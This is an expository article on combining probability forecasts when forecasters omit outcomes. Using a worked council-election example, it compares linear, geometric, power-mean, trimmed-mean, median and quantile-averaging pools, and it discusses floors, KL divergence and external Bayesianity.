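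Polymarket, another prediction market, handles new candidates differently. Its *Negative Risk Markets* explains that some markets open with named outcomes, placeholders such as "Person A", and "Other". When a new candidate emerges, Polymarket assigns a placeholder to that candidate, and the meaning of "Other" narrows. Anna's shares in "Other" would stop covering Davis once he was assigned a placeholder. The documentation therefore advises people not to trade "Other" directly. Its price is the chance that the winner will still have no name on the list at the end, rather than the chance that someone outside the current list will win.

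Anyone who pools forecasts must also decide whether "someone else" includes candidates who enter later. The Manifold approach is fairer to a forecaster who wrote 0.1 for "someone else" before Davis entered, since she meant it to include people like him. But Anna can hold shares in both Davis and "Other" without deciding between them, whereas a pool needs a separate number for Davis. Until the forecaster updates, we know only that her probability for him is between 0 and 0.1.

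One could also set her forecast aside until she updates it. Metaculus does this with withdrawn forecasts. In its example, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and Bailey then withdraws. The site's combined forecast is a median, so it becomes 50%, halfway between Alex's and Cedar's forecasts. If Bailey counted as 0%, the median would be 20%. Setting a forecast aside avoids inventing a number for Davis, but it also discards what the forecaster knew about Adams and Baker.

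### Asking again with the full list

The most direct remedy is to combine everyone's lists, send the combined list back and ask each forecaster for a probability for every name. A forecaster who had ruled Davis out can then write 0, and one who had forgotten him can consider him. The forecasters are no longer fully independent, since they learn from the list that somebody took Davis seriously. But that information is useful, and leaving the probabilities off the list limits how much they copy each other.

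Long lists create a different problem, because they can inflate the probabilities forecasters give to unlikely outcomes. In the simple model of partition dependence, a stated probability is a weighted average of an equal share for each outcome and the forecaster's considered opinion. Suppose equal shares have a weight of 0.2 and the combined list has 20 names, 16 of them fringe candidates whom a forecaster would give 0.001 each after careful thought. She will state 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108 for each. That gives the 16 a combined probability of about 17%, when she would give them 1.6% after careful thought. It would be better to ask about the few omitted candidates who matter and group the rest.

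The organiser can also ask only a random sample of the forecasters who left an outcome out. Suppose 10 of 40 forecasters list Davis, at 40% on average, so that zero filling gives him 10%. The organiser picks 10 of the other 30 at random and asks them about Davis, and they give him 4% on average. Using 4% for all 30 raises his pooled probability to (10 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.04)/40 = 13%. To make room, the probabilities those 30 gave to other candidates must shrink by 4%. This takes ten short questions and works for any reason for omission except a refusal to judge.

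### A small floor under every outcome

If nobody can ask again, a cautious organiser can give every outcome a small minimum probability. With m outcomes on the combined list, the adjusted forecast is

new p(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε/m,

where ε is a small number. This is the same as adding a forecaster who always gives every outcome an equal chance, with a weight of ε. With a linear pool it makes no difference whether you adjust each forecast before pooling or adjust the pool afterwards.

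The floor keeps an individual forecast's log score finite and can worsen it only slightly. Forecaster 2 gave Adams and Baker 0.5 each. With ε = 0.04 and four candidates, she gives them 0.49 each, and Clark and Davis 0.01 each. If Adams wins, her log score worsens from 0.69 to 0.71. If Davis wins, it is 4.6 instead of infinite.

The floor matters far less in a linear pool than in a geometric pool, where a single zero eliminates an outcome, because one forecaster's positive number is enough to keep an outcome above zero in a linear pool. The floor raises Davis only from 0.167 to 0.170, which hardly addresses the possibility that two forecasters forgot him. It also leaves a winner whom nobody named with no probability, unless "someone else" is on the combined list and gets a floor too.

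The size of the floor should depend on the length of the list. Some people add a fixed 0.01 to every outcome and rescale. With four outcomes, this gives the imaginary even-handed forecaster 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the weight. With 50 outcomes, he gets 0.5/1.5, or a third, and a favourite at 0.9 falls to 0.61. Fixing his weight ε instead keeps his influence the same however long the list is.

Metaculus uses a floor for questions whose answer is a number or a date. Each forecast is a curve over a range of values, and according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a uniform distribution of height 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme log scores. If the range is scaled to length 1, this adds an area of 0.01, which is like including a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the range and has about 1% of the weight. Naming more outcomes can't lower this floor, but the organiser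 still has to choose where the range begins and ends.

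## How does geometric pooling treat an unlisted outcome?

The geometric pool multiplies the forecasters' probabilities where the linear pool adds them, so a single zero removes an outcome however likely the other forecasters think it. For n forecasters whose weights sum to 1,

pooled probability of x = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ,

where c is whatever number makes the pooled probabilities sum to 1.

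The arithmetic is easier in odds. Neyman pools two forecasts of (60%, 36%, 4%) and (75%, 5%, 20%), which are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4 as odds. The geometric means of the pairs are 15, 3 and 2, which sum to 20, so the pool is (75%, 15%, 10%). Multiplying all of one forecaster's numbers by a constant doesn't change the pool, because the normalizing constant c cancels it. With only two outcomes, the rule reduces to the geometric mean of the odds, which is how the recession forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 gave 0.75.

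### One zero is a veto

In the council election, zero filling gives the geometric pool these inputs:

| | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.391 | 0.356 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric pool | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

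Forecasters 1 and 2 both left Davis off their lists, and either omission alone makes his probability in the geometric pool zero. Forecaster 3 gives Davis a 50% chance of winning, but this has no effect on the pooled probability. If Davis wins, the pool's log score is infinite.

The geometric pool gives an outcome positive probability only if every forecaster does, whereas the linear pool requires only one forecaster to do so. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules to a logical "and" and a logical "or". Adding a forecaster to a geometric pool can therefore remove outcomes but never restore one. If each of 40 forecasters independently has a 95% chance of remembering to list a strong candidate, the chance that all of them list him is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the geometric pool gives him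 zero probability, while the linear pool typically lowers his probability by about a twentieth.

If no outcome is on every list, all the geometric means are 0, so no constant c can make them sum to 1 and the pool is undefined. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, note that people usually define the rule only for forecasts that are positive everywhere. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, require only one outcome to which both forecasters give a positive probability. Some programs return even odds when one forecaster says 0 and the other says 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, point out that this convention is added to the rule and does not follow from it.

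The mistakes that distort a linear pool of open-ended forecasts can do even more damage to a geometric one. If nobody notices that "Sarah Adams" and "Adams" are the same person, the geometric pool gives both entries 0%, because each is missing from at least one list, and gives Baker 100%. If Forecaster 4 is then added and lists "a Conservative" and Davis, no entry is on all four lists, so the geometric pool is undefined.

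If a forecaster leaves some probability unassigned, the geometric pool also loses it, because scaling her numbers up to sum to 1 doesn't change the pool. Metaculus's "Auto-sum" button had the same effect.

Perhaps the worst case arises when forecasters agree that an outsider might win but name different outsiders. Forecaster 1 gives Clark 0.1 and Forecaster 3 gives Davis 0.5, so both think there is at least a 10% chance that neither Adams nor Baker will win. The geometric pool of these two forecasts puts that chance at 0, but merging Clark and Davis into "someone else" before pooling raises it to 26%. The order of merging and pooling made only a modest difference for the Democrats in the earlier example, which had no zeros, but with unlisted outcomes it can determine whether an event gets a substantial probability or none.

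### How much the floor decides

The usual repair is to replace each zero with a small number and rescale. The table shows what happens to the election forecasts:

| Number in place of each zero | Clark, geometric pool | Davis, geometric pool | Davis, linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.006% | 0.01% | 16.7% |

The forecasters' opinions are the same in every row. But if Davis wins, the geometric pool's log score is 3.1, 4.6 or 9.2, depending on a number that somebody probably chose to keep a program from crashing. The linear pool's log score is about 1.8 in every row.

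If the forecasters who omit an outcome have a total weight of W, dividing the floor by 1,000 divides that outcome's geometric mean by 1,000 to the power W. Two of the three forecasters omit Davis, so W is 2/3 and the divisor is 100.

A single omission can also change the geometric pool substantially. Suppose nine of ten forecasters give an event a probability of 0.3, and the tenth leaves it out. The geometric pool is 23% with a floor of 0.01 and 10% with a floor of 0.000001, while the linear pool is 27% with either floor. So the floor for geometric pooling has to be a reasonable estimate of the probability the tenth forecaster would have given, rather than an arbitrary tiny number, but her list doesn't provide that estimate.

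### Two directions of one divergence

Both pools are as close as possible to the individual forecasts, but they measure closeness in opposite directions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two forecasts is

KL(p, q) = the sum over outcomes of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)),

where outcomes with p(x) = 0 contribute nothing. It is the extra log score that someone who believes p expects to pay for announcing q instead. It is 0 when the forecasts are the same, and it generally changes if you swap them.

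*A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses this asymmetry to derive both rules. The linear pool is the q that minimises the weighted sum of KL(pᵢ, q), and the geometric pool is the q that minimises the weighted sum of KL(q, pᵢ).

The first result follows from the log score. In the weighted sum of KL(pᵢ, q), the only part that depends on q is

−(the sum over outcomes of (w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)) ln q(x)).

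Someone who believes the linear pool expects this log score from announcing q. Honest reporting minimises the expected log score, so the best q is the linear pool.

For the other direction, let g be the geometric pool and Z the sum of the weighted geometric means before rescaling. The weighted sum of KL(q, pᵢ) then works out as

KL(q, g) − ln Z,

which is smallest when q = g. In the election, Z is 0.391 + 0.356 = 0.747, so the smallest possible value is −ln 0.747, or about 0.29.

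Each pool treats zeros as it does because of when its divergence becomes infinite. KL(pᵢ, q) is infinite if q gives 0 to anything forecaster i thinks possible. The linear pool must therefore give Davis a positive probability, or it would be infinitely far from Forecaster 3. KL(q, pᵢ) is infinite if q gives a positive probability to anything forecaster i gives 0. The geometric pool must therefore give him 0, or it would be infinitely far from Forecasters 1 and 2. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) calls the two directions "zero-avoiding" and "zero-forcing".

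KL(q, pᵢ) is also the amount that forecaster i would lose on average if q were the true distribution. The forecasters would therefore be least wrong overall if the geometric pool were the true distribution. But the pool gives no chance of winning to a candidate whom even one forecaster left out, which is a poor assumption when the lists may be incomplete.

### Power means

Between the two rules lies a whole family. The power mean with exponent r is

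(w₁p₁(x)^r + … + wₙpₙ(x)^r)^(1/r),

calculated for each outcome and then rescaled. An exponent of 1 gives the linear pool, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric pool. Very large exponents pick out the highest probability that anyone gave, and very negative ones the lowest. Koliander and colleagues prove that each of these rules also minimises a divergence of its own, from a family that includes both directions of KL.

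When r is above 0, a zero merely adds nothing to the sum, so there is no veto. If k of n equally weighted forecasters list an outcome, its power mean before rescaling is (k/n)^(1/r) times the power mean among those who list it. The linear pool multiplies by k/n, while an exponent of ½ multiplies by its square:

| Exponent | Adams | Baker | Clark | Davis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.391 | 0.318 | 0.048 | 0.242 |
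| 1 (linear) | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| ½ | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.013 | 0.066 |
| 0 (geometric) | 0.524 | 0.476 | 0 | 0 |

An exponent of ½ is a compromise that leaves Davis with 6.6% without requiring a floor. But somebody still has to choose the exponent, which, like a floor, determines how much an omission lowers the pooled probability. With an exponent of 0.1, the factor for Davis is (1/3)¹⁰, about 1 in 59,000, and his probability falls to 0.001%, although formally there is still no veto because it stays above zero.

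Razafindralambo and colleagues give a reason to keep the exponent between 0 and 1. They prove that, for positive forecasts, any exponent in this range yields a log score at least as good as the average of the individual forecasters' log scores, whichever outcome occurs. For the geometric pool, this follows because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so the pool's score before rescaling equals the forecasters' average score. The geometric means never sum to more than 1, so rescaling cannot lower the probabilities.

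The guarantee can fail outside the range. In their example for the lowest-probability rule, the forecasts are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99), and the first outcome occurs. The minimums, 0.01 and 0.1, rescale to 0.09 and 0.91, which gives a log score of 2.40, slightly worse than the forecasters' average of 2.36. The best exponent varied from about 0.3 to 1.6 in their tests on image and text classifiers, so the theorem gives a safe range but doesn't determine the best rule.

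The guarantee also doesn't help with unlisted outcomes. If Davis wins, two of the forecasters have infinite log scores, so the forecasters' average score is infinite, and the geometric pool satisfies the guarantee even though its own score is also infinite.

### Updating before or after pooling

One of the main arguments for geometric pooling concerns new information. Suppose Davis withdraws. You could remove him from the pooled forecast and rescale, or each forecaster could remove him and rescale before you pool again. Ideally, both methods would give the same answer.

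With the linear pool, the result depends on whether Davis is removed before or after pooling. Removing Davis from the pool and dividing the rest by 0.833 gives Adams 0.52. If the forecasters update first, Forecaster 3 moves to 0.4 for Adams and 0.6 for Baker, the other two forecasts don't change, and Adams gets (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.50. The geometric pool gives Adams 0.524 in both cases, because eliminating some of the possibilities leaves the ratios between the others unchanged (*Composite Bayesian inference*, 2015).

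The same holds for evidence that does not eliminate a candidate. Suppose a poll result is twice as likely if Adams is going to win as if anyone else is. To update on it, a forecaster doubles Adams's probability and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The linear pool gives Adams 0.60 if you pool first and 0.58 if the forecasters update first, while the geometric pool gives 0.69 either way.

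A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if updating the forecasts on shared evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Genest, McConway and Schervish credit the term to Madansky in 1964 in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Genest had earlier shown, in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, that the geometric pool is the only such rule under certain regularity conditions. Koliander and colleagues' version of this result requires the pooled probability of x to depend only on the forecasters' probabilities for x, apart from the rescaling.

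Koliander and colleagues show that an externally Bayesian rule that also pools each event separately, without rescaling, as the linear pool does, must copy one forecaster. The answer from any other rule depends on how the outcomes are grouped, on whether news arrives before or after pooling, or on both.

The linear pool's failure looks less serious once you let the weights change. In the lottery interpretation, each forecast has some probability of being the true one, and news should alter those probabilities. Forecasters 1 and 2 gave "Davis does not win" a probability of 1, and Forecaster 3 gave it 0.5. Updating equal weights in proportion gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the linear pool of the updated forecasts is then

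0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.52,

the same as removing Davis from the original pool. The inconsistency comes from keeping the weights fixed. Whether Forecaster 3 deserves to lose influence because a candidate he rated highly has withdrawn is another matter. If Davis fell ill, it seems unfair.

Being externally Bayesian also has a drawback when zeros come from omissions. Updating multiplies each probability by a number that reflects the evidence, and any multiple of 0 is 0. Once Forecaster 2's omission has given Davis a pooled probability of 0, even a poll that puts him 30 points ahead cannot raise it.

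### When low probabilities rest on evidence

Neyman gives an example in which averaging clearly goes wrong. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert finds nothing under Bed 1 and reports (0.04%, 49.98%, 49.98%). Another finds nothing under Bed 2 and reports (49.98%, 0.04%, 49.98%). Together they have almost proved that the monster is under Bed 3. The linear pool gives Bed 3 only 49.98%, while the geometric pool gives it about 94.6%.

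The geometric pool does well because it responds to differences between small probabilities. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), it combines the forecasts (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) into about (0.03, 0.97). If the first expert lowered 0.001 to 0.0001, the geometric pool would fall from about 0.03 to 0.01, while the linear pool would stay at about 0.25. If the expert has a good reason for the lower probability, a pool should reflect it.

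Exact zeros can deserve this respect too. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two tosses of a coin, where two people start with the same probabilities: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. You see the first toss land heads and a colleague sees the second land tails:

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
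| Your colleague | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pool | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Geometric pool | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric pool is exactly right in this case. More generally, if two people start with the same probabilities and each learns something that rules out some possibilities, geometric pooling gives the probabilities that either would have after learning both facts.

Pettigrew and Weisberg don't think this is much of an argument for the geometric pool in particular, because harmonic pooling has the same property. So does a rule that ignores everything about your colleague's forecast except which outcomes have zero probability. The property depends only on the zeros, which show what your colleague saw, and you could find that out more easily by asking.

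This works only if a zero means that someone has looked. In a modified version of Neyman's story, neither expert has looked under any bed. The first doesn't know that Bed 1 exists and reports (0, ½, ½), and the second doesn't know about Bed 2 and reports (½, 0, ½). These numbers are almost identical to the originals, and the geometric pool gives Bed 3 a probability of 1. Each bed should get 1/3, since nobody has any evidence. The linear pool gives (¼, ¼, ½), which is also wrong but much closer.

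A list with Davis missing could come from either version of the story. Geometric pooling treats it as the first.

### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of pool with the choice of scoring rule. For any two outcomes, each forecaster has a gap between the reward he would get if the first happened and the reward he would get if the second did. Their method, quasi-arithmetic pooling, is to look for the forecast whose gaps are the weighted averages of the forecasters' gaps.

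With the log score, the gap between Adams and Baker is ln p(Adams) − ln p(Baker). The three forecasters' gaps are 0.693, 0 and −0.405, which average 0.096. A forecast with that gap makes Adams 1.10 times as likely as Baker, which is the geometric pool's ratio of 0.524 to 0.476. With the Brier score, the gap is twice the difference between the two probabilities. Averaging these gaps is the same as averaging the probabilities, which gives the linear pool.

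They also show that the matching pool has the best guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random, and that the improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs. For the election, the linear pool's Brier score is 0.096 better than the forecasters' average whoever wins, including Davis. The geometric pool improves on their average log score by 0.29 if Adams or Baker wins. If Clark or Davis wins, both the pool's log score and the forecasters' average are infinite, so the difference is undefined.

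Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a judgement about which probabilities differ most. Someone who uses the log score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different, while someone who uses the Brier score treats them as very similar. On the logarithmic scale, 0 is infinitely far from both, so an organiser who can't tell whether a 0 stands for an unstated 0.005 has a good reason not to pool on that scale. This is a stronger reason to remove the zeros than to choose either pool. If forecasters give honest small probabilities for every name, the log score and the geometric pool work well together.

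### What the reports must mean

To choose between pooling rules, Tammet and colleagues ask what two reports about a yes-or-no question would have to mean for each rule to give the correct probability. For reports of 0.3 and 0.8, averaging gives 0.55, geometric pooling gives 0.57, and multiplying the odds gives 0.63.

Averaging is correct when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. For example, a question about "Cambridge" could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the probability of yes is 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and the two readings are equally likely, the overall probability of yes is 0.55.

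Multiplying the odds is correct when both forecasters started from even odds, saw independent evidence about the same case, and reported well-calibrated probabilities. Two reports of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) then combine to odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94. If the forecasters started from another shared probability π, multiplying counts their starting odds twice, so the product must be multiplied by (1 − π)/π.

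Geometric pooling is correct in more specialised cases. One is when both forecasters report the same evidence, so their probabilities agree and the average would also be correct. Another is when their evidence is independent but both exaggerate it, reporting odds of 16 to 1 when 4 to 1 would be justified. Geometric pooling takes the square root of each forecaster's odds, which removes the exaggeration, and multiplies the results, which combines the evidence.

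Geometric pooling can also combine whole distributions over an unknown rate. If two analysts start with the same flat distribution, and one sees 12 failures in 20 tasks while the other sees 18 in 20, the geometric pool is what one analyst would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove the general result, and note that such a pool reflects the right proportion of failures but understates the strength of the evidence, because there were 40 tasks in total.

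Tammet and colleagues then simulated each situation and measured the cost of using the wrong rule. The table gives the average loss in bits per forecast, where a bit is about 0.69 on the natural-log score:

| Situation | Averaging | Geometric pooling | Multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative cases | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Exaggerated independent evidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |

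On these figures, geometric pooling looks like the safest choice, since it is never far behind averaging and sometimes well ahead. But every simulated source answers the question, and the researchers keep all the pooled values between 0.000001 and 0.999999, so the simulations don't show what happens when a forecaster leaves an outcome blank.

The conditions are more useful for the election than the simulated costs. Suppose it is unclear whether Davis will be allowed to stand. Forecaster 3 assumes that he will, and the other two assume that he won't. Their forecasts then describe alternative cases, and if the chance that he stands is one in three, averaging gives him the correct probability, 0.167. If Forecasters 1 and 2 instead know that he has missed the deadline for nominations, the geometric pool's 0 is correct, and their lists should override Forecaster 3's. If they have never heard of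 him, their zeros are neither evidence against him nor a forecast for a case in which he doesn't stand, and there is no reason to use them in any of the three rules.

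## How do trimmed means, medians and quantile averages treat an unlisted outcome?

A trimmed mean discards the most extreme probabilities for each outcome and averages the rest. A few omissions, counted as zeros, may therefore do no harm, whereas a single one eliminates the outcome from a geometric pool. But if only a few forecasters list an outcome, the trimmed mean discards their probabilities too and gives the outcome a probability of zero.

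The trimmed mean of the probabilities that n forecasters gave to an outcome is the average of the n − 2t that remain after dropping the t highest and the t lowest. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, which is the middle probability, or the average of the middle two if n is even.

### Which zeros survive trimming

Suppose four of five forecasters give an outcome 0.5 and the fifth forgets to list it. With zero filling, the linear pool is 0.4. A trimmed mean with t = 1 drops the 0 and one of the 0.5s and averages the other three to get 0.5, so the omission doesn't lower the result. If only one of the five lists the outcome, at 0.5, the linear pool is 0.1 and the trimmed mean is 0.

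In general, suppose k of the n forecasters list an outcome. If k is no more than t, every positive probability is among the t highest, and the outcome gets 0. If no more than t forecasters omit it, all the zeros are among the t lowest and drop out. Between these extremes,

trimmed mean = (sum of the k − t lowest stated probabilities) / (n − 2t).

The table shows the result for ten forecasters when everyone who lists the outcome gives it 0.5:

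| Forecasters who list it | Linear pool | Trimmed, t = 1 | Trimmed, t = 2 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.438 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Trimming shifts the average towards the majority's forecasts. The median gives a probability of 0 to any outcome that fewer than half of the forecasters list. In this example, it rises from 0 to 0.5 as the number of forecasters who list the outcome rises from four to six.

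This is an advantage when omissions are occasional lapses. If 40 forecasters each have a 95% chance of remembering to list a strong candidate, dropping four probabilities from each end removes every omission in about 95% of cases. But trimming also discards rare listings, which may be the best-informed opinions in the group. If only three of the 40 list Davis, because they know about an endorsement that the others haven't heard of, the same trimming discards all three of their probabilities for him.

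### Medians that don't add up to 1

In the council election, the probabilities for Adams are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so his median is 0.5, and Baker's is 0.3. Clark and Davis each have two zeros and one positive probability, so their medians are 0. The four medians sum to 0.8, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives Adams 0.625 and Baker 0.375. If Davis wins, the log score is infinite, as it is for the geometric pool. With three forecasters, the trimmed mean with t = 1 is the same as the median.

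Replacing each zero with a small floor makes the log score finite, but the floor then largely determines the score. With a floor of 0.01, the median gives Davis 1.2% after rescaling, and the log score if he wins is 4.4. With a floor of 0.000001, the score is 13.6. The geometric pool's scores with the same floors were 3.1 and 9.2. Its probability for Davis still partly reflects Forecaster 3's 0.5, whereas the median for Davis before rescaling is the floor itself.

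The medians don't sum to 1 because trimming keeps different forecasters for different outcomes. Adams's median is Forecaster 2's number, while Baker's is the 0.3 that Forecasters 1 and 3 both gave. Dietrich and List's warning about weights that vary from event to event applies here too. The total can also exceed 1. If three forecasts are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), every median is 0.5 and they sum to 1.5. If each of three forecasters is certain of a different candidate, every median is 0, so the medians can't be rescaled to sum to 1.

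With three or more outcomes, the results of a trimmed mean can't always sum to 1. This follows from the characterisation theorem, because a trimmed mean depends only on the probabilities for the outcome in question and preserves zeros, but isn't a weighted average with fixed weights. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, because the median probability of "no" is always 1 minus the median probability of "yes".

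In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää classes trimmed means and medians among the rules whose result always stays between the lowest and highest forecast. Rescaling can push a result outside this range, as it does for Adams, who ends up with 0.625 although no forecaster gave him more than 0.6.

The effect is much worse when forecasters name different outsiders. Suppose ten forecasters all give a favourite 0.7, and each gives the remaining 0.3 to a different outsider. The linear pool gives the favourite 0.7 and each outsider 0.03. Trimming just the highest and lowest probability for each outcome leaves every outsider with 0, and rescaling then raises the favourite to 1. The trimmed pool therefore gives the favourite no chance of losing, although every forecaster put that chance at 30%. Merging the outsiders into "someone else" before pooling would have kept the 30%.

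### Dropping whole forecasters

You can avoid rescaling by dropping whole forecasts instead of individual probabilities. Each remaining forecast sums to 1, so the average does too. The result is a linear pool in which the dropped forecasters have zero weight.

For the council election, one could drop the forecaster whose probabilities are furthest from the linear pool, measured by the sum of squared differences. Forecaster 3 is furthest, at 0.171, compared with 0.064 and 0.051 for the other two. The average of the remaining forecasts is Adams 0.55, Baker 0.4, Clark 0.05 and Davis 0. Clark keeps a positive probability although only one forecaster listed him, because that person's forecast as a whole was not unusual. Davis gets 0 because only Forecaster 3 listed him.

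In the example with ten outsiders, dropping any two forecasters leaves the favourite at 0.7 and the eight remaining outsiders at 0.0375 each. This is far better than treating the favourite as certain, but it still removes two outsiders for no good reason.

You can also trim only the low end, where the zeros are. If you drop the lowest probability for each council candidate and rescale, Adams gets 0.44, Baker 0.32, Clark 0.04 and Davis 0.20. Davis gets slightly more than in the linear pool because one of his two zeros is gone. Dropping both zeros would leave only Forecaster 3's 0.5, as averaging over listers does, so one-sided trimming moves part of the way towards that method and shares some of its bias.

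If there are enough past results, they can be used to choose how much to trim and from which end. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) does this for 90 methods of forecasting large losses on the FTSE 100, the main British share index, choosing the amount of trimming at each of 1,800 dates. When only the lowest forecasts could be dropped, the chosen amount of trimming was almost zero, so the result was close to the plain average. These forecasts are single numbers, not lists of outcomes, and an election for council leader has far fewer than 1,800 earlier results to learn from.

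### Exterior and interior trimming

Most research on trimming probability forecasts concerns quantities such as inflation, whose possible values have a natural order. Each forecast then has a mean, which gives a simple way to decide whom to drop. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014), in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*, propose two methods. Exterior trimming drops the forecasters with the lowest and highest means, and interior trimming drops those with means in the middle. A linear pool then combines the rest.

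The two methods change the pool's spread in opposite directions. Suppose five economists predict growth of 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% on average, each with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each pool's variance is again 1 plus the average squared distance of the means from 2%:

| | Means kept | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1.73 |
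| Exterior trimming | 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Interior trimming | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 1.87 |

Jose and colleagues recommend exterior trimming when forecasters disagree widely, because the linear pool then tends to be underconfident, with a spread too wide for its errors. They recommend interior trimming when forecasters are overconfident and mostly agree, because the pool is then too narrow.

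Tests on the US and European Surveys of Professional Forecasters showed that pools with exterior or interior trimming can outperform the linear pool. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) summarises the American results: exterior trimming reduced the impact of underconfident forecasts of inflation, while interior trimming reduced the impact of overconfident forecasts of growth. The better method differed between two questions in the same survey, so an organiser needs some record of past errors to choose a method.

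The choice between exterior and interior trimming also matters when only one forecaster considers an outcome likely. If one economist expects a deep recession and the others give it no probability, her forecast will usually have the lowest mean. Exterior trimming then drops her forecast, so the average gives the recession no probability, while interior trimming keeps her forecast and gives it more weight.

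Jose and colleagues also trim by cumulative probability, the probability that the outcome is at or below a given value. At each value, they drop the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities and average the rest. Different forecasters can be dropped at different values, but the trimmed average never needs rescaling, because each forecaster's cumulative probability rises from 0 to 1 without falling and so the average does too.

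This doesn't work for candidates, because they have no natural order. If you put the four council candidates in alphabetical order and take the median of the cumulative probabilities, Adams gets 0.5, Baker 0.4, Clark 0.1 and Davis 0. If you move Davis to second in the order, he gets 0.1 and Clark gets 0.

Fully trimming cumulative probabilities leaves their median, which *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes using instead of the average. That paper shows that the median is better calibrated than the average when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Grushka-Cockayne et al. later studied overconfident forecasters and concluded that the average's prediction intervals contain the outcome too often and the median's too rarely, so they recommend a trimmed average between the two. They tested this on random forests, a machine-learning method that pools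 hundreds of overconfident statistical models, so it is uncertain how far their conclusion applies to people.

### Averaging quantiles

Forecasts of a number can also be combined by averaging their quantiles. A quantile is the value that the result has a given probability of not exceeding. For example, the 90% quantile for hospital admissions is the number that admissions have a 90% chance of staying at or below. To average quantiles, we choose a probability, such as 90%, and average the values that the forecasters give for it, whereas averaging probabilities means averaging the probabilities they give for a chosen value.

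If one forecaster is sure that the answer is 10 and another is sure that it is 20, averaging their probabilities gives each value a 50% chance. Averaging their quantiles instead gives 15 at every quantile, because every quantile is 10 in one forecast and 20 in the other. The combined forecast then gives a 100% chance to 15, which neither forecaster listed, and no chance to 10 or 20.

Whether 15 is sensible depends on why the forecasters disagree. If both are estimating the length of the same bridge from a photograph, 15 is a reasonable compromise. If a committee will have 10 members under one law and 20 under another, and they disagree about which law will pass, 15 is impossible.

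*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging quantiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a lower variance. The linear pool of the two hospital-admissions models had a standard deviation of 12.7. If both forecasts are bell curves, averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 7.5, the average of the models' own standard deviations of 10 and 5.

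Both methods can be described as drawing a percentile at random and reading off each model's prediction at that percentile. The linear pool then picks one of the two predictions at random, with equal probability, so the gap between the models adds to its spread. Quantile averaging takes their midpoint, so its spread is smaller and the gap between the means affects only where the pooled forecast is centred.

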